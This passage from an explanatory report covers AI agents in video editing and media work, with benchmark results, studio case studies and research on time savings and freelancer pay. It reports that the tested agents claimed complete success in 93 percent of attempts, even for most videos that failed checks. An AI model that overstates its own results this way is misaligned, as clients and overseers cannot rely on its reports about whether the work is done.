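The test is much less reliable for a single video, where its results agreed only slightly with the majority of editors. The editors also disagreed a good deal among themselves. A client could use the scores to choose between agents, but the same AI judges aren't reliable enough to approve a finished advertisement.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness. These are some of the results:

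| Agent | Assignments completed, of 56 | Editors preferred it or saw no difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, with editing advice | 15 (26.8%) | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 13 (23.2%) | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 12 (21.4%) | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 10 (17.9%) | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenCode | 6 (10.7%) | 13.1% |

The average score across all 16 agents was 14 percent. The ranking at the top is uncertain because each agent tried each assignment only once, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the best score runs from about 16 to 40 percent. GPT-6 Astra was given about 1,900 words of editing advice on matters such as reading a brief and reviewing a cut. The advice may have helped, but three extra completions could easily be due to chance.

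The editors preferred the human version in 83.5 percent of their judgments. Nobody told them which version was which, so this result makes it unlikely that bias against AI explains most of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The result may understate the gap between AI and experienced professionals, since some of the human versions came from users' public submissions.

#### What went wrong

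Quality alone caused 562 of the 771 failures. When editors explained why they had chosen the human version, they usually praised something in it, and they named a fault in the AI's video in fewer than half their notes. They mentioned overall polish in over half the notes, the choice of shots in about a third, and lettering and graphics in nearly as many. The agents changed shots 72% as often as the human editors, and their longest still shot lasted 1.5 times as long.

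The agents made some clear mistakes. Those that worked through written commands left out 5.9 percent of required spoken lines, and some videos repeated footage or had audio faults. But most of the gap was in the finishing. Story was a relative strength. Editors cited it more often when they preferred an agent's version than when they rejected it, and one liked how directly an agent's video got into a heist.

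The agents did worst on short vertical videos for social media. Editors chose the agent's version or had no preference in only 6.8 percent of judgments on these videos, compared with 28.7 percent on the public exercises. The vertical videos needed captions, colour matching and reframing, and graphics especially influenced how editors judged them. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the editing agency made the human versions of the social media videos, while those for the exercises came from the public submissions.

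Trying several agents would have limited benefit, because they tended to fail the same assignments. On 35 of the 56 assignments, all 16 agents failed. If their successes had been spread randomly across the assignments, all 16 would have failed on only about five. Even a client who ran all 16 and always picked the best result would have had only 21 completed videos.

Somebody would also need to check the agents' work, because they reported complete success in 93 percent of their attempts and for 95.5 percent of the videos that failed at least one test.

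### Why another test gives scores above 70 percent

AI models score much higher on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. As in the other two tests, human experts compare an AI's work with another expert's. In February 2026, the best model won or tied 74 percent of comparisons, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares the tests. GDPval's tasks took people about seven hours on average and mostly involved research and writing, and the results were often Microsoft Office files.

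The media jobs in the test include film and video editors, audio and video technicians, producers and directors, text editors, and journalists. *GDPval* (2025) puts the combined earnings of producers and directors in the United States at $16.6 billion a year. The 74 percent figure combines results from all 44 occupations, so it doesn't measure how well AI edits film.

A separate score for each media job would also need to be interpreted cautiously. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses GDPval to estimate the economic value of AI systems, notes that the public set has only five tasks per occupation. Changing the verdict on one task would move the score for film editing by 20 percentage points. OpenAI's full set has 30 tasks per occupation, which is still few for a job as varied as editing.

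Scores also vary between broad tests of professional work. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best model passed 45.9 percent of the 122 public tasks, which have verifiable outcomes. Timeline-Bench is much more informative than either broad test for someone who commissions video, even though its scores are lower and its sample is smaller.

### From test scores to jobs

The tests differ from ordinary commissions in ways that can make agents look either better or worse than they would be at work.

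The briefs are unusually complete. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each one contained everything needed, and asked freelancers for anything missing. In real work, finding out what the client wants is often part of the job. An agent that can animate the tree-care script might still struggle if the owner only said, "We need something for our website."

The agents also could not talk to anyone. Their instructions on the Remote Labor Index included "Do not ask any questions", and the test excluded work that inherently requires contact with clients. Without that contact, agents avoid a hard part of many jobs but also lose an easy way to improve their work. If the tree-care company could reply that the second scene was too slow, the agent might produce an acceptable video on its next attempt.

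Work inside an organisation also depends on context such as house rules and earlier decisions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI does research rather than media production, so this is only indirect evidence of how agents would perform in a studio.

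The Remote Labor Index left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which lowers the score compared with the whole freelance market. It also left out coaching, project management and on-location photography, which probably raises the score. The 15.8 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of freelance work that agents can do.

On Timeline-Bench, the typical video that failed only on quality was about one point short on a ten-point scale. A small improvement in the agents could make many of these videos pass, so low scores today are weak evidence that scores will stay low. The small gap also means an editor may already be able to fix many of the failed videos.

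#### When is an attempt worth paying for?

Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a professional if the result is unacceptable. Let *p* be the chance of success, *H* the professional's price, *a* the cost of the attempt and *c* the cost of checking it. The expected cost is *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*. Trying the agent first saves money only if

*a* + *c* < *pH*.

At a 15.8 percent chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if it and the checking together cost less than about $32 on a $200 project, or about $100 on a $633 project. Fable 5's spending limit of $150 exceeds both amounts, although many attempts would have cost less than the limit. On Timeline-Bench, the best agent cost an estimated $9.76 per attempt and succeeded 26.8 percent of the time, so an attempt would be worthwhile on any editing job priced above about $36, before counting the cost of checking.

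Clients could do better by choosing projects that suit the agent, such as simple sound effects, or worse if they failed to notice bad work. The cost of failed attempts is also easy to overlook. Mazeika and colleagues leave it out of "autoflation", their measure of how much the cost of all 240 projects falls if buyers use AI wherever it does an acceptable job for less than a person. When the agent fails, the formula counts only the professional's price.

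#### Sixteen percent of projects

Imagine a studio with three employees and 25 commissions a month. Fifteen are small and take four hours each, and ten are large and take 44 hours each, for a total of 500 hours. An agent finishes four of the 25, so its automation rate is 16 percent. The effect on the studio's hours could still vary enormously:

| What the agent does | Human hours saved | Share of all hours |
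|---|---|---|
| Finishes four small commissions | 16 | 3% |
| Finishes four small commissions, but people spend half an hour checking each of the 25 attempts | 3.5 | 1% |
| Finishes four small commissions and saves a fifth of the time on the others | 113 | 23% |
| Finishes four large commissions | 176 | 35% |

Similarly, in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for only 1.2 percent of the total value.

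Saved hours don't translate directly into lost jobs. Saving 16 hours a month gives each of the studio's three employees about five extra hours, and the studio would be unlikely to dismiss anyone as a result. Saving 176 hours frees roughly one person's monthly workload, though new orders could fill that time.

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on these tests rise, but mainly as an assistant for separate tasks. They compare the likely change to programming, where people now spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. The top score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent when they wrote this and has since roughly quadrupled, but their argument was about how self-contained the tasks are, so it would also apply to a score of 90 percent.

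A low automation rate can still seriously harm particular people. If the four small commissions were all logos that the studio used to buy from one freelancer, that freelancer would lose all their work from the studio, while its three employees would keep their jobs.

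## Which steps do people still do?

People still decide what a video should convey, choose between generated versions, fix the faults and deal with the client. Much of this now takes less time per shot. They do more reviewing, though, because AI produces far more footage.

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* describes how Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, eastern China, worked in 2026. A typical drama passes through three groups of one or two people each. The first builds the characters and settings, the second generates the footage and the third edits it. A team leader reviews the work throughout and decides what needs more work. The article is a magazine feature, so its figures come from a few people's experience rather than systematic measurement.

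### Stating intent

A person still has to turn a script or a client's wishes into instructions for the AI. One prompt at Qidian described a fight in a watch repair shop and specified the camera, lenses, light sources and action in each shot. In the three-second opening shot, a man roars and lunges for a pocket watch.

Generators follow explicit instructions better than a general aim. For *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026), He, Yu and colleagues interviewed six experienced filmmakers and four design students who use AI video tools. A director said that AI can move the camera closer when told to, but doesn't understand what the move means in a particular scene. Broad requests for a feeling such as loneliness often produced exaggerated or generic images. The students knew what feeling they wanted, but not which to change to get it: the framing, the composition or the camera movement.

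The technical part of this step is shrinking. He and colleagues built a system that turns a vague request into a written intention for the user to confirm, then suggests several ways to film it. Qidian's platform, Yudian, writes an outline from the single word "script", using recent viral trends and popular dramas, and a team leader checks it before the system writes dialogue. Accepting the suggested outline may be good enough for a formulaic drama, but a client who wants to say something particular still has to explain what it is.

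### Preparing references

References are pictures and descriptions that show the generator what a character, room or product looks like. Before designing Doki, Liu and colleagues looked at how creators already worked. One creator typically spent three to five hours making characters for a project.

A reference picture narrows the range of results, but they still vary. The creator who spent hours on characters still got versions that didn't match, and repeatedly checked and adjusted them. Artists at Qidian also try to make characters look less artificial. For the female lead of a romance, they tried several costumes and asked for more skin texture and "natural imperfections".

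Reuse is reducing the work in this step. Qidian keeps a digital prop room of characters, locations, objects and lighting setups for future productions. Four hours spent on a character works out at four minutes a shot if the character appears in 60 shots, and 24 seconds if it appears in 600. A long serial therefore benefits much more than a single advertisement.

### Repeated generation and selection

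Huang, who is 26, makes AI dramas for a production company in Shanghai. She usually needs three to five attempts to get a usable version of a shot, watching each result and deciding whether to try again, and this fills much of her day. People in the industry call it "drawing cards", and some studios have employed "card operators" just to do it. An attempt may take only a few minutes, but it can take 10 or 20 during the afternoon rush. Huang told Sixth Tone that not knowing what she will get makes the process "a little addictive".

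People have to generate a scene repeatedly partly because a prompt gives them only loose control. The creators interviewed by He and colleagues could usually get the shot size they asked for, but had less control over camera angles, movement and where people stood. One director could spend a whole afternoon generating variations of a single scene.

Chen Jie, a project director at Qidian, used to review perhaps 20 shots a week. He now reviews dozens, and sometimes hundreds, every day. "I'm almost numb to it now," he said. If he reviewed 100 shots in an eight-hour day and did nothing else, he would have less than five minutes to watch each one, compare it with the shots around it and explain what to change.

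The number of attempts per shot will probably fall. Qidian has added a tool for placing characters and objects in 3D space, which gives the model a clearer layout to follow. But cheaper attempts make it easier to ask for more versions, so total reviewing time could stay the same or rise.

Software could take over some of the selection too. A separate model at Qidian assesses each project on more than ten criteria, including whether the cliffhanger is strong enough. That may help find weak episodes, but on Timeline-Bench, AI judges agreed only slightly with most editors about individual videos. A team leader would therefore be unwise to let such a model make the final choice.

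### Checking continuity

Huang described a sofa that seats one person in one shot and two in the next. Its leather can also turn into fabric. She and her colleagues fix these errors by supplying reference images and generating the shot again.

An effects artist told Narayan and colleagues that generative models keep no lasting representation of a character or place. Another said problems appear once a generated shot goes into a sequence, where characters change from shot to shot and the lighting doesn't match. A person checking continuity therefore has to compare shots, since each one may look good alone.

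Late changes add more checking. For *CraftTrace*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed six filmmakers about edits that affect many shots, such as replacing a character. The filmmakers had to find the affected shots, change them one by one with similar prompts, and compare the results by hand. Editing models accept only clips of up to about 30 seconds, so people also have to cut up longer videos and put them back together.

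CraftTrace, a prototype that Li and colleagues built, works out which characters and settings appear in which shots of a finished video. The user changes a character once, and an agent carries the change through the video. People will therefore likely spend much less time finding the affected shots, but someone still needs to check the edited video, since a mistake in the new character would also spread to every shot. Twelve people tested the prototype and five professional filmmakers reviewed it, and the results support its use mainly for trying out ideas and making quick prototypes.

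How much checking is worthwhile depends on the job. Many people watching a one-minute episode on a phone won't notice that the sofa has changed, but a furniture company would.

### Repairing detail

Young employees at Qidian retouch AI-generated faces in Photoshop. Chen Jie says the characters can look "oily" and fine details often look wrong when he freezes a frame.

People also repair ordinary footage. Ma Shuan, a lighting artist with nearly two decades in film, uses AI to remove things that the camera shouldn't have recorded. One battle scene had modern concrete structures in the background. Another showed crew members' hands holding arrows that had to appear to hang in the air beside an actor's face.

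Ma says AI can finish some clean-up in about half a day instead of two or three. For other jobs, including some background fixes, conventional tools are still faster. They also let him change one thing reliably, while he calls every AI result "a gamble".

Cleaning up filmed footage is the clearest case of a step that is taking people less time. The savings don't carry over directly to generated footage, because it has faults of its own. For example, a studio could save time on removing crew members' hands from filmed shots but spend more time correcting the hands in generated ones.

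### Compositing and final-pixel work

Final-pixel work means finishing the picture to the standard shown to the audience. Narayan and colleagues found that effects artists rarely used generative AI for finished pictures. They used it mainly for early ideas, quick visualisations and testing technical approaches. Their 12 interviews and 26 news articles point to several reasons:

- **Control:** Artists need to change one layer of a shot without disturbing the others.
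- **Continuity:** Characters and lighting have to stay the same across a sequence.
- **Fidelity:** An effect has to look real enough to blend into the film around it.
- **Rights:** A studio needs to know what went into an image and where its own files go.
- **Pipeline fit:** The next artist has to be able to open the work and revise it.

The interviewees had credits on Hollywood productions and from one to more than 25 years of experience. Senior people saw more benefit in AI than juniors. One studio owner used AI to think through whether a shot needed a full computer-generated scene or a simpler arrangement of flat images. This let him rule out bad approaches before taking an artist off another job.

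Twelve people cannot represent the global effects industry, and recruitment was difficult because many artists were frustrated with the state of the industry. The age of the evidence is a bigger problem, because the article appeared in July 2026 but the news stories date from January to June 2025.

AI has reached finished productions much more widely since then. Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, reports that most of Netflix's use in the first half of the year was in post-production. Vivek (2026), in *Netflix says it has used AI in over 300 titles*, gives examples that include crowds, battles and environments. *Dream machine* (2026) cites a press report that the second season of Amazon's *House of David* used more than 350 AI shots. These figures make it hard to argue that generative AI is mainly for drafts. But a count of titles doesn't show how much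 of each title AI made or how much work people did afterwards.

#### What remains after 60 or 70 percent

Фильм Про's *Не просто жмём кнопки*, a Russian summary that links to a Variety article about the Netflix-owned effects company Eyeline Studios, says Eyeline's vice president Mohsen Mousavi acknowledged that generative models can do 60 to 70 percent of the work. That would leave 30 to 40 percent for people. VIEW Conference's *Mohsen Mousavi* (2026) lists his October 2026 talk at the computer graphics conference in Turin under the title "Artists in the Loop".

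According to the summary, the last 30 percent is what matters in film. Artists have to keep faces stable, reach the necessary resolution and retain full creative control. The percentage is an executive's rough estimate, relayed second-hand, and could refer to time, cost or how finished a shot looks. An image that looks 70 percent finished could still need most of the original work if an artist has to rebuild it to make changes.

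Eyeline films the actors and then changes the location, crowd, lighting or even the camera position, rather than generating whole shots from a text prompt. For the football drama *Brazil '70*, it made stadium crowds by combining filmed people, conventional computer graphics and generative techniques. Mousavi said the crowds would have been very difficult to make within the budget using conventional methods alone.

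Water remains a problem because simulations of it are unpredictable. More realistic physics would only partly help, since artists often want water to behave unrealistically for dramatic effect. Eyeline wants to let artists set the water's thickness, speed and foam at chosen moments without ruining the rest of the simulation. If it succeeds, artists may finish shots faster, but they will still have to decide what the water should do.

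### Sound and pacing

An editor decides how long each shot lasts, which sounds accompany it and when the music builds or stops. To find out what editors look for, Law, Li and Narechania generated 70 experimental advertisements for 35 real brands (*How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality*, 2026). A language model planned the shots, and ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 turned each plan into a 15-second video.

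Six editors with five to thirteen years of experience wrote down what worked, what didn't and what they would change. They then explained their comments in hour-long interviews. Law and colleagues sorted the written comments into six main subjects:

| Subject | Videos discussed, of 70 | Example of a criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and its match with the picture | 51 | The music stays at the same energy level throughout |
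| Story | 46 | A waiter delivers drinks before anyone prepares them |
| Composition, colour and captions | 41 | A caption covers a model's face |
| Continuity between shots | 39 | A warm gym gives way to a bright pitch and then a dark skyline |
| Message and brand | 38 | Yoga, sprinting and skipping leave the product unclear |
| Pacing | 30 | Quick cuts spoil the restful mood of an advertisement about sleep |

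The numbers include praise, so they aren't failure rates. One editor said a cut in an Adidas advertisement was "timed perfectly" with a heavy bass note. Another liked how the sound of a bouncing basketball changed into the sound of kicks as the picture moved to football.

Software can easily insert a silence into an advertisement, but an editor has to judge whether viewers will understand it. Silence worked in one advertisement at the moment when a woman put on noise-cancelling headphones. It failed in a Dior advertisement, where the opening was so quiet that an editor checked whether the sound was on.

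Some of the problems may have come from the instructions. Law and colleagues told the language model that shots should average 1.2 seconds, which was typical of the real advertisements they had collected. That pace is reasonable for sports clothing but strange for a mattress. A better prompt might have fixed the rushed cuts without a better model.

The study is more useful as a guide to what editors notice than as a measure of how good AI advertisements are. It had no human-made videos for comparison. The editors completed only 70 reviews, an average of one per video, so the study provides little evidence of how often they would agree. Law and colleagues had also rejected two other video models for frequently leaving out planned shots, which removed one common kind of failure from the sample.

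Many of the corrections would be quick. An editor can move the waiter to a later point in seconds, and lowering a caption takes little longer. But a missing reaction or a badly framed product could require a new shot. The mechanical part of editing is therefore shrinking faster than the work of watching the whole video to find mistakes.

### Factual and rights checks

Qidian made one electric-vehicle campaign without needing the car in its studio. Staff described the vehicle and what it should do, and the model generated it. Somebody then has to make sure that the car looks like the one on sale and doesn't do anything the real one can't, because models make mistakes like the Mercedes that drove backwards in the editors' study.

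A person has to check any claim a generated picture makes about a product, because the generator only makes the picture plausible. For the lemonade advertisement, this means comparing the sugar claim with laboratory results and the generated bottle with the real one. An agent could do part of this checking if it had the evidence, but the company would still be responsible for the claim.

Rights checks start with looking for logos that shouldn't be there. The editors spotted a Nike shoe in an advertisement for Lululemon and a Nike shirt in one for Apple. Software should be able to find most such logos. Establishing which copyrighted works influenced a generated picture is harder, because the influence may not be visible in the picture.

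Studios also have to protect their own material. One owner told Narayan and colleagues that keeping proprietary assets out of public models is "a hard rule." A freelancer kept sensitive files in controlled systems, and another preferred open-source tools on a local computer. Freelancers could lose future work by breaking a client's rules, so they have a strong reason to check even if nobody supervises them.

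This step is probably growing. AI can automate some comparisons, but it also raises questions that editors rarely had to ask when they worked with the studio's own footage.

### Client approval

The client decides whether the video is what they wanted, and the operator has to work out what the client means. An effects artist called Maya told Narayan and colleagues that interpreting vague notes is half her job. Her example was "Make it cooler but warmer." The client might want cooler colours and a friendlier expression, or something else, and Maya uses her knowledge of the project to decide which.

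AI could help by producing several interpretations for the client to compare, but it can also create false confidence. In one job, attractive AI-generated work helped a studio win initial approval, but artists still had to do the difficult work of rebuilding everything in conventional 3D software.

Large changes can take a lot of work even when each shot is easy to generate. When one creator observed by Liu and colleagues moved a story from Tokyo to Barcelona, he had to revisit every prompt and generate all the clips again. Drafts are becoming quicker to prepare, but there is less evidence that approval is getting faster, and clients who see more versions may ask for more changes.

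The client's standards also determine how much of the other work is worth doing. Chen Jie once spent weeks perfecting the first few dozen seconds of a game company's promotional video. The video got 48,000 likes, which he found disappointing for such a large company. He now aims "simply to deliver what the client is paying for".

### Operator hours for a 60-shot video

The table uses an invented 60-shot video as an example. The four attempts per shot are the middle of Huang's range, and the four hours of reference work match the time that the creator in Liu and colleagues' paper spent on characters. The other figures are assumptions. The last column shows the figures if a better model halved the attempts and cut the number of shots needing repair from 15 to 6.

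| Step | Assumption | Hours now | Hours with a better model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stating intent | 3 minutes a shot | 3 | 3 |
| Preparing references | Characters and settings | 4 | 4 |
| Generating and selecting | 4 attempts a shot, 3 minutes of attention each | 12 | 6 |
| Checking continuity | 2 minutes a shot | 2 | 2 |
| Repairing detail | 15 shots, 40 minutes each | 10 | 4 |
| Compositing and finishing | Titles, layers and colour | 4 | 4 |
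| Sound and pacing | Assembly, trimming and mix | 6 | 6 |
| Factual and rights checks | Claims, product and logos | 2 | 2 |
| Client approval | One round of notes and small changes | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **46** | **34** |

The better model saves 12 hours, or 26 percent. If every shot came out right the first time and needed no repair, the total would still be 27 hours, because somebody would have to watch the shots and do the other steps. Any savings beyond that would have to come from steps such as sound and reference work.

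These hours exclude time spent waiting for clips to generate. The four attempts produce 240 clips, which would take 12 hours to generate one after another at three minutes each, or 60 hours at a busy-hour wait of 15 minutes each. Operators can work on other shots while they wait, so waiting delays delivery more than it adds to labour.

Suppose the client wants a different coat on a character who appears in 30 shots. Regenerating those shots takes six hours of the operator's attention at the original rate, and checking continuity takes another hour. An agent that could change the coat in every shot might save most of the six hours.

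### Human judgement or temporary gaps?

Much of this evidence fits two explanations. People may still do these steps because the steps call for human judgement, or because current models cannot do them but the next ones will.

The recent trend supports the second reading. Chen Hao, a technical director at Qidian who had spent nearly a decade learning visual effects software, said that one click could sometimes produce something better than two or three days of his work. Studios are also trying to capture people's judgement. At Qidian, lighting artists, animators and cinematographers are turning their craft into prompts and presets that less experienced colleagues can use. There is little reason to expect people to keep correcting plain errors, such as a changing sofa or a misshapen hand, indefinitely.

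Judgement matters more where there is no single correct result. Filmmakers can now use AI to change the camera movement after filming, but the model has to invent whatever the camera didn't record. Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Cinematography*, built a tool that shows these gaps before the model generates anything. It checks for three problems:

- The camera never saw a surface from the necessary direction.
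- The camera saw it, but without enough detail for a closer view.
- The camera didn't record the performer from that side at that moment.

A slider moves the planned shot between the camera's original path and the new one, and shows how much the model would have to invent at each position. The filmmaker can then change the plan, film more material or accept what the model invents. Filming again can supply the missing side of a building, but it can't reproduce an actor's exact expression from an earlier take.

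Seven experienced filmmakers who tried the tool sometimes had to choose between getting the shot they wanted and keeping the recorded performance authentic. A better model could generate a more convincing face, but the expression wouldn't be the one the actor made. That may be acceptable for a distant figure in a crowd but not for the lead in an emotional scene.

People therefore seem much less likely to keep doing repairs, continuity checks and repeated attempts than to keep setting the intent and handling client approval. Sound and pacing fall somewhere in between, because models can learn common techniques but the right choice depends on the video's purpose.

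Even where judgement is still needed, it may not take many people. Huang says actors and cinematographers on live-action sets used to bring their own ideas to a scene. On her AI dramas, one or two people make almost every creative decision.

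## How much time do the tools save, and who gains from it?

Estimates of the time AI saves on media work range from nothing on some small design jobs to a tenfold speedup on one television effects sequence. The biggest figures mostly come from companies describing their own projects. Experiments that time people doing the same work with and without AI tend to find smaller savings.

The person who works faster may not keep the benefit, because clients can ask for a lower price. In experiments, people pay less for work when they know AI helped with it. Translators met this problem early, when clients started paying them to correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch.

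### Designers and product managers against the clock

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 product designers, who lay out the screens of apps and websites, and 50 product managers, who plan what a product should do. All four researchers work for Figma, which makes design software. Everyone was given the same social media screens and asked to edit them to match a picture. A random half of each group could use Figma Make, an AI tool that turns written requests into working designs, and the other half edited by hand.

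| Job | Time saved by designers | Time saved by product managers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Make a dark version of the screen | −1 min 21 s | 3 min 13 s |
| Add an item to a menu | 1 min 10 s | 4 min 34 s |
| Make comments open when a user clicks an icon | 7 min 41 s | 15 min |
| All three | 7 min 30 s (17%) | 22 min 46 s (35%) |

The time saving averaged about 20 percent across the three jobs and both groups. For designers, only the saving on the third job was clearly more than chance. Their total saving was of borderline statistical significance, and in a second version of the analysis it was only about three minutes.

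With the tool, the share of product managers who could finish the third job also rose by 38 percentage points. In the second version of the analysis, managers working by hand took about 26 minutes longer than designers over the three jobs, and the tool saved them 22 minutes. A manager with the tool was therefore nearly as fast as a designer without it. That helps a manager who would otherwise wait for a designer, but the designer may lose a small order.

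Participants worked from a picture of the finished result, so they didn't have to decide what it should be, which is a large part of normal design work. The times also cover only people who finished, so the groups being compared may differ slightly. Figma has a commercial interest in the answer, although the weak result for professional designers doesn't serve that interest. The results include delays from when the tool sometimes failed to produce an editable design, so a more reliable version might save more time.

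Some savings don't shorten working hours. *Micro-Edits* (Tran, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for the small timing changes that follow a rough cut, such as lengthening a pause or cutting earlier to a listener's face. In tests with 16 experienced editors, the tools reduced mechanical effort and helped the editors explore more alternatives. An editor who saves 20 minutes and uses them to try four more pause lengths may deliver a better scene in the same time.

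### Making advertisements with an AI partner

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on creative production. In October 2024, 2,234 Americans, each paired with either another person or an AI agent, made online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each team had 40 minutes, a shared workspace and a chat window. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could do almost everything a person could, including writing and editing the text, choosing pictures, generating new ones with DALL-E 3, and sending messages. Only the human could submit the finished advertisement. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but nearly 95 percent of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

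People with an AI partner made about 5.8 advertisements each, 50 percent more than the 3.8 made by each person in a human pair. But a human pair made about 7.7 advertisements in total, so a manager who replaced one member of the pair with the agent would get three quarters of the output from half the staff.

It's unclear how much of this gain came from the AI's help, because Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone. Both members of a human pair had to approve each submission, so some of the gain could have come from not having to agree with a stranger. If a person alone could make five advertisements in 40 minutes, the agent would have added fewer than one.

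#### Better text, worse pictures and no more clicks

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. They scored the text from human-AI teams about 0.3 points higher and the pictures about 0.1 points lower. They were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The AI-assisted texts were more alike, which could be a problem for a brand that wants to stand out.

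Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of team did about equally well on click rate, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Ju and Aral argue that there was a real gain that the average doesn't show, because better text went with more clicks. They estimate that the AI teams' better text raised the click rate by about 1 percent, or roughly 15 extra clicks per million views, which an advertiser would struggle to notice.

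The finding that the pictures were weaker may also be out of date, since image generators have improved a great deal since 2024. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether an experienced art director would gain as much.

Making more advertisements helps a client who can test them. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) reports field experiments in which versions refined with AI were concentrated among the best performers, but the advertisers still needed live tests to identify which to use. A large retailer can run those tests cheaply, so it gains more from having 50 percent more advertisements to choose from than a tree surgeon who wants one good one.

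#### More instructions, less typing

People with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages than people with a human partner and made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages were about the task, such as requests for a picture of a professional at a desk. Human partners used more of their messages for apologies, encouragement and small talk.

People who kept their messages to the AI on task tended to make better advertisements, and those who chatted with it tended to make worse ones. Human pairs who had friendly conversations tended to produce more. These are correlations, and people who are good at advertising may also be good at giving instructions. People who handed more of the writing to the AI tended to produce better but more similar text, and slightly fewer advertisements.

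A 40-minute experiment can't show whether the gain lasts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that randomised trials isolate the effect of AI well but often lack realism. Motivation could also change over a working year. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which people volunteered less effort when AI got the credit for the creative part of a task. The experiment didn't test whether the reduced effort cancels out productivity gains in real companies.

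### Ten times faster than what?

In July 2025, Netflix told investors that generative AI had helped create a sequence of a building collapsing in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series (Netflix, 2025). Its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said the sequence took a tenth of the time it would have taken with traditional effects tools, and that the show could not have afforded it without AI.

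The conventional version never existed. According to TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX*, the filmmakers had ten days left and had already committed the budget. Kevin Baillie of Eyeline, Netflix's effects company, said his team had budgeted the sequence and found that traditional effects "would have been like 10x more". Effects studios estimate costs for a living, so this is better than a guess. But it leaves out several things a fair comparison would need:

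- the working hours of everyone involved, including time spent on rejected versions
- a conventional sequence of similar length and quality
- a share of the two years or so that Eyeline spent developing its method
- results from other sequences, including those where AI saved little

The claim also covers only one sequence. If that sequence would have taken 5 percent of the effects work on a series, doing it ten times faster would cut the total by 4.5 percent. Investors who heard "ten times" may have imagined a much larger saving.

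A newer claim is more modest and covers more footage. In *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, Gerut (2026) quotes Sarandos as saying that AI-enhanced footage for *The American Experiment* took half the time and half the money. He doesn't say in the quoted remarks what he was comparing it with. Those savings are at least closer to what we would expect from other evidence, particularly for historical battles and other scenes that are expensive to film.

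*El Eternauta* had no money left for a conventional sequence, so the AI version probably didn't take a job from anyone. It gave Eyeline's artists extra work. The same method could still displace artists on a later production that has the budget to pay them.

### The freelancer's bind

A freelancer who works faster earns more per hour if the price of a job stays the same, but Hasan's interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers suggest that it often doesn't. Of the 30 people interviewed, 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Designers and media workers had the highest rate of use, with all but one of the 11 using it.

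Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, and that lowers the price of the work. An invented example shows why refusing doesn't help. Suppose a banner used to take six hours and sell for $60, and AI cuts the time to two hours:

| Price of a banner | Hourly pay with AI | Hourly pay without AI |
|---:|---:|---:|
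| $60 | $30 | $10 |
| $20 | $10 | $3.33 |
| $15 | $7.50 | $2.50 |

At any given price, a freelancer earns three times as much per hour with AI as without it, so nearly everyone will use it. But once the price falls below $20, freelancers with AI earn less per hour than they did before anyone had it. They also need three times as many orders to fill the day.

The interviews include several accounts of falling prices. A former graphic designer said freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now did it "for one, two, three dollars". The marketer mentioned earlier faced similar pressure from clients who told her, "I can do this with AI, too." A freelancer in her position may have to take the lower offer because many others are competing for the same job.

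Hasan rightly presents the bind as a proposition to test. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. The former designer blamed cheap logos mostly on inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and less on AI and template websites such as Canva. Most participants were students, whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, and he coded the interviews without a second human to check his judgement.

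He proposes tracking the price of the same kind of task over time, and the share of jobs that go to new accounts. Researchers could also ask clients whether they mention AI when they bargain over prices. A good test would compare these tasks with ones that AI barely affects, because logo prices could fall for other reasons. If prices for AI-suited tasks fell no faster than the rest, the argument for the bind would be much less convincing.

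### Paying less because AI helped

Experiments give stronger evidence that buyers may pay workers less when they know the workers used AI. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently paid workers less if the workers had used AI, both in imagined scenarios and when setting real payments to gig workers.

The researchers attribute the penalty to beliefs that the worker made less effort and contributed less of the central idea. The penalty held across different tasks, forms of payment and opinions of the work's quality.

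Paying less for a faster job can be fair. Suppose a client cuts a designer's price by 30 percent because of AI. If AI halves the time the job takes, the designer earns 40 percent more per hour. But hourly pay falls if AI saves less than 30 percent of the time. At the 17 percent that designers saved in Figma's trial, it would fall by about 16 percent. Clients who assume that AI does everything in minutes will tend to overestimate the time saved, so designers' hourly pay could often fall.

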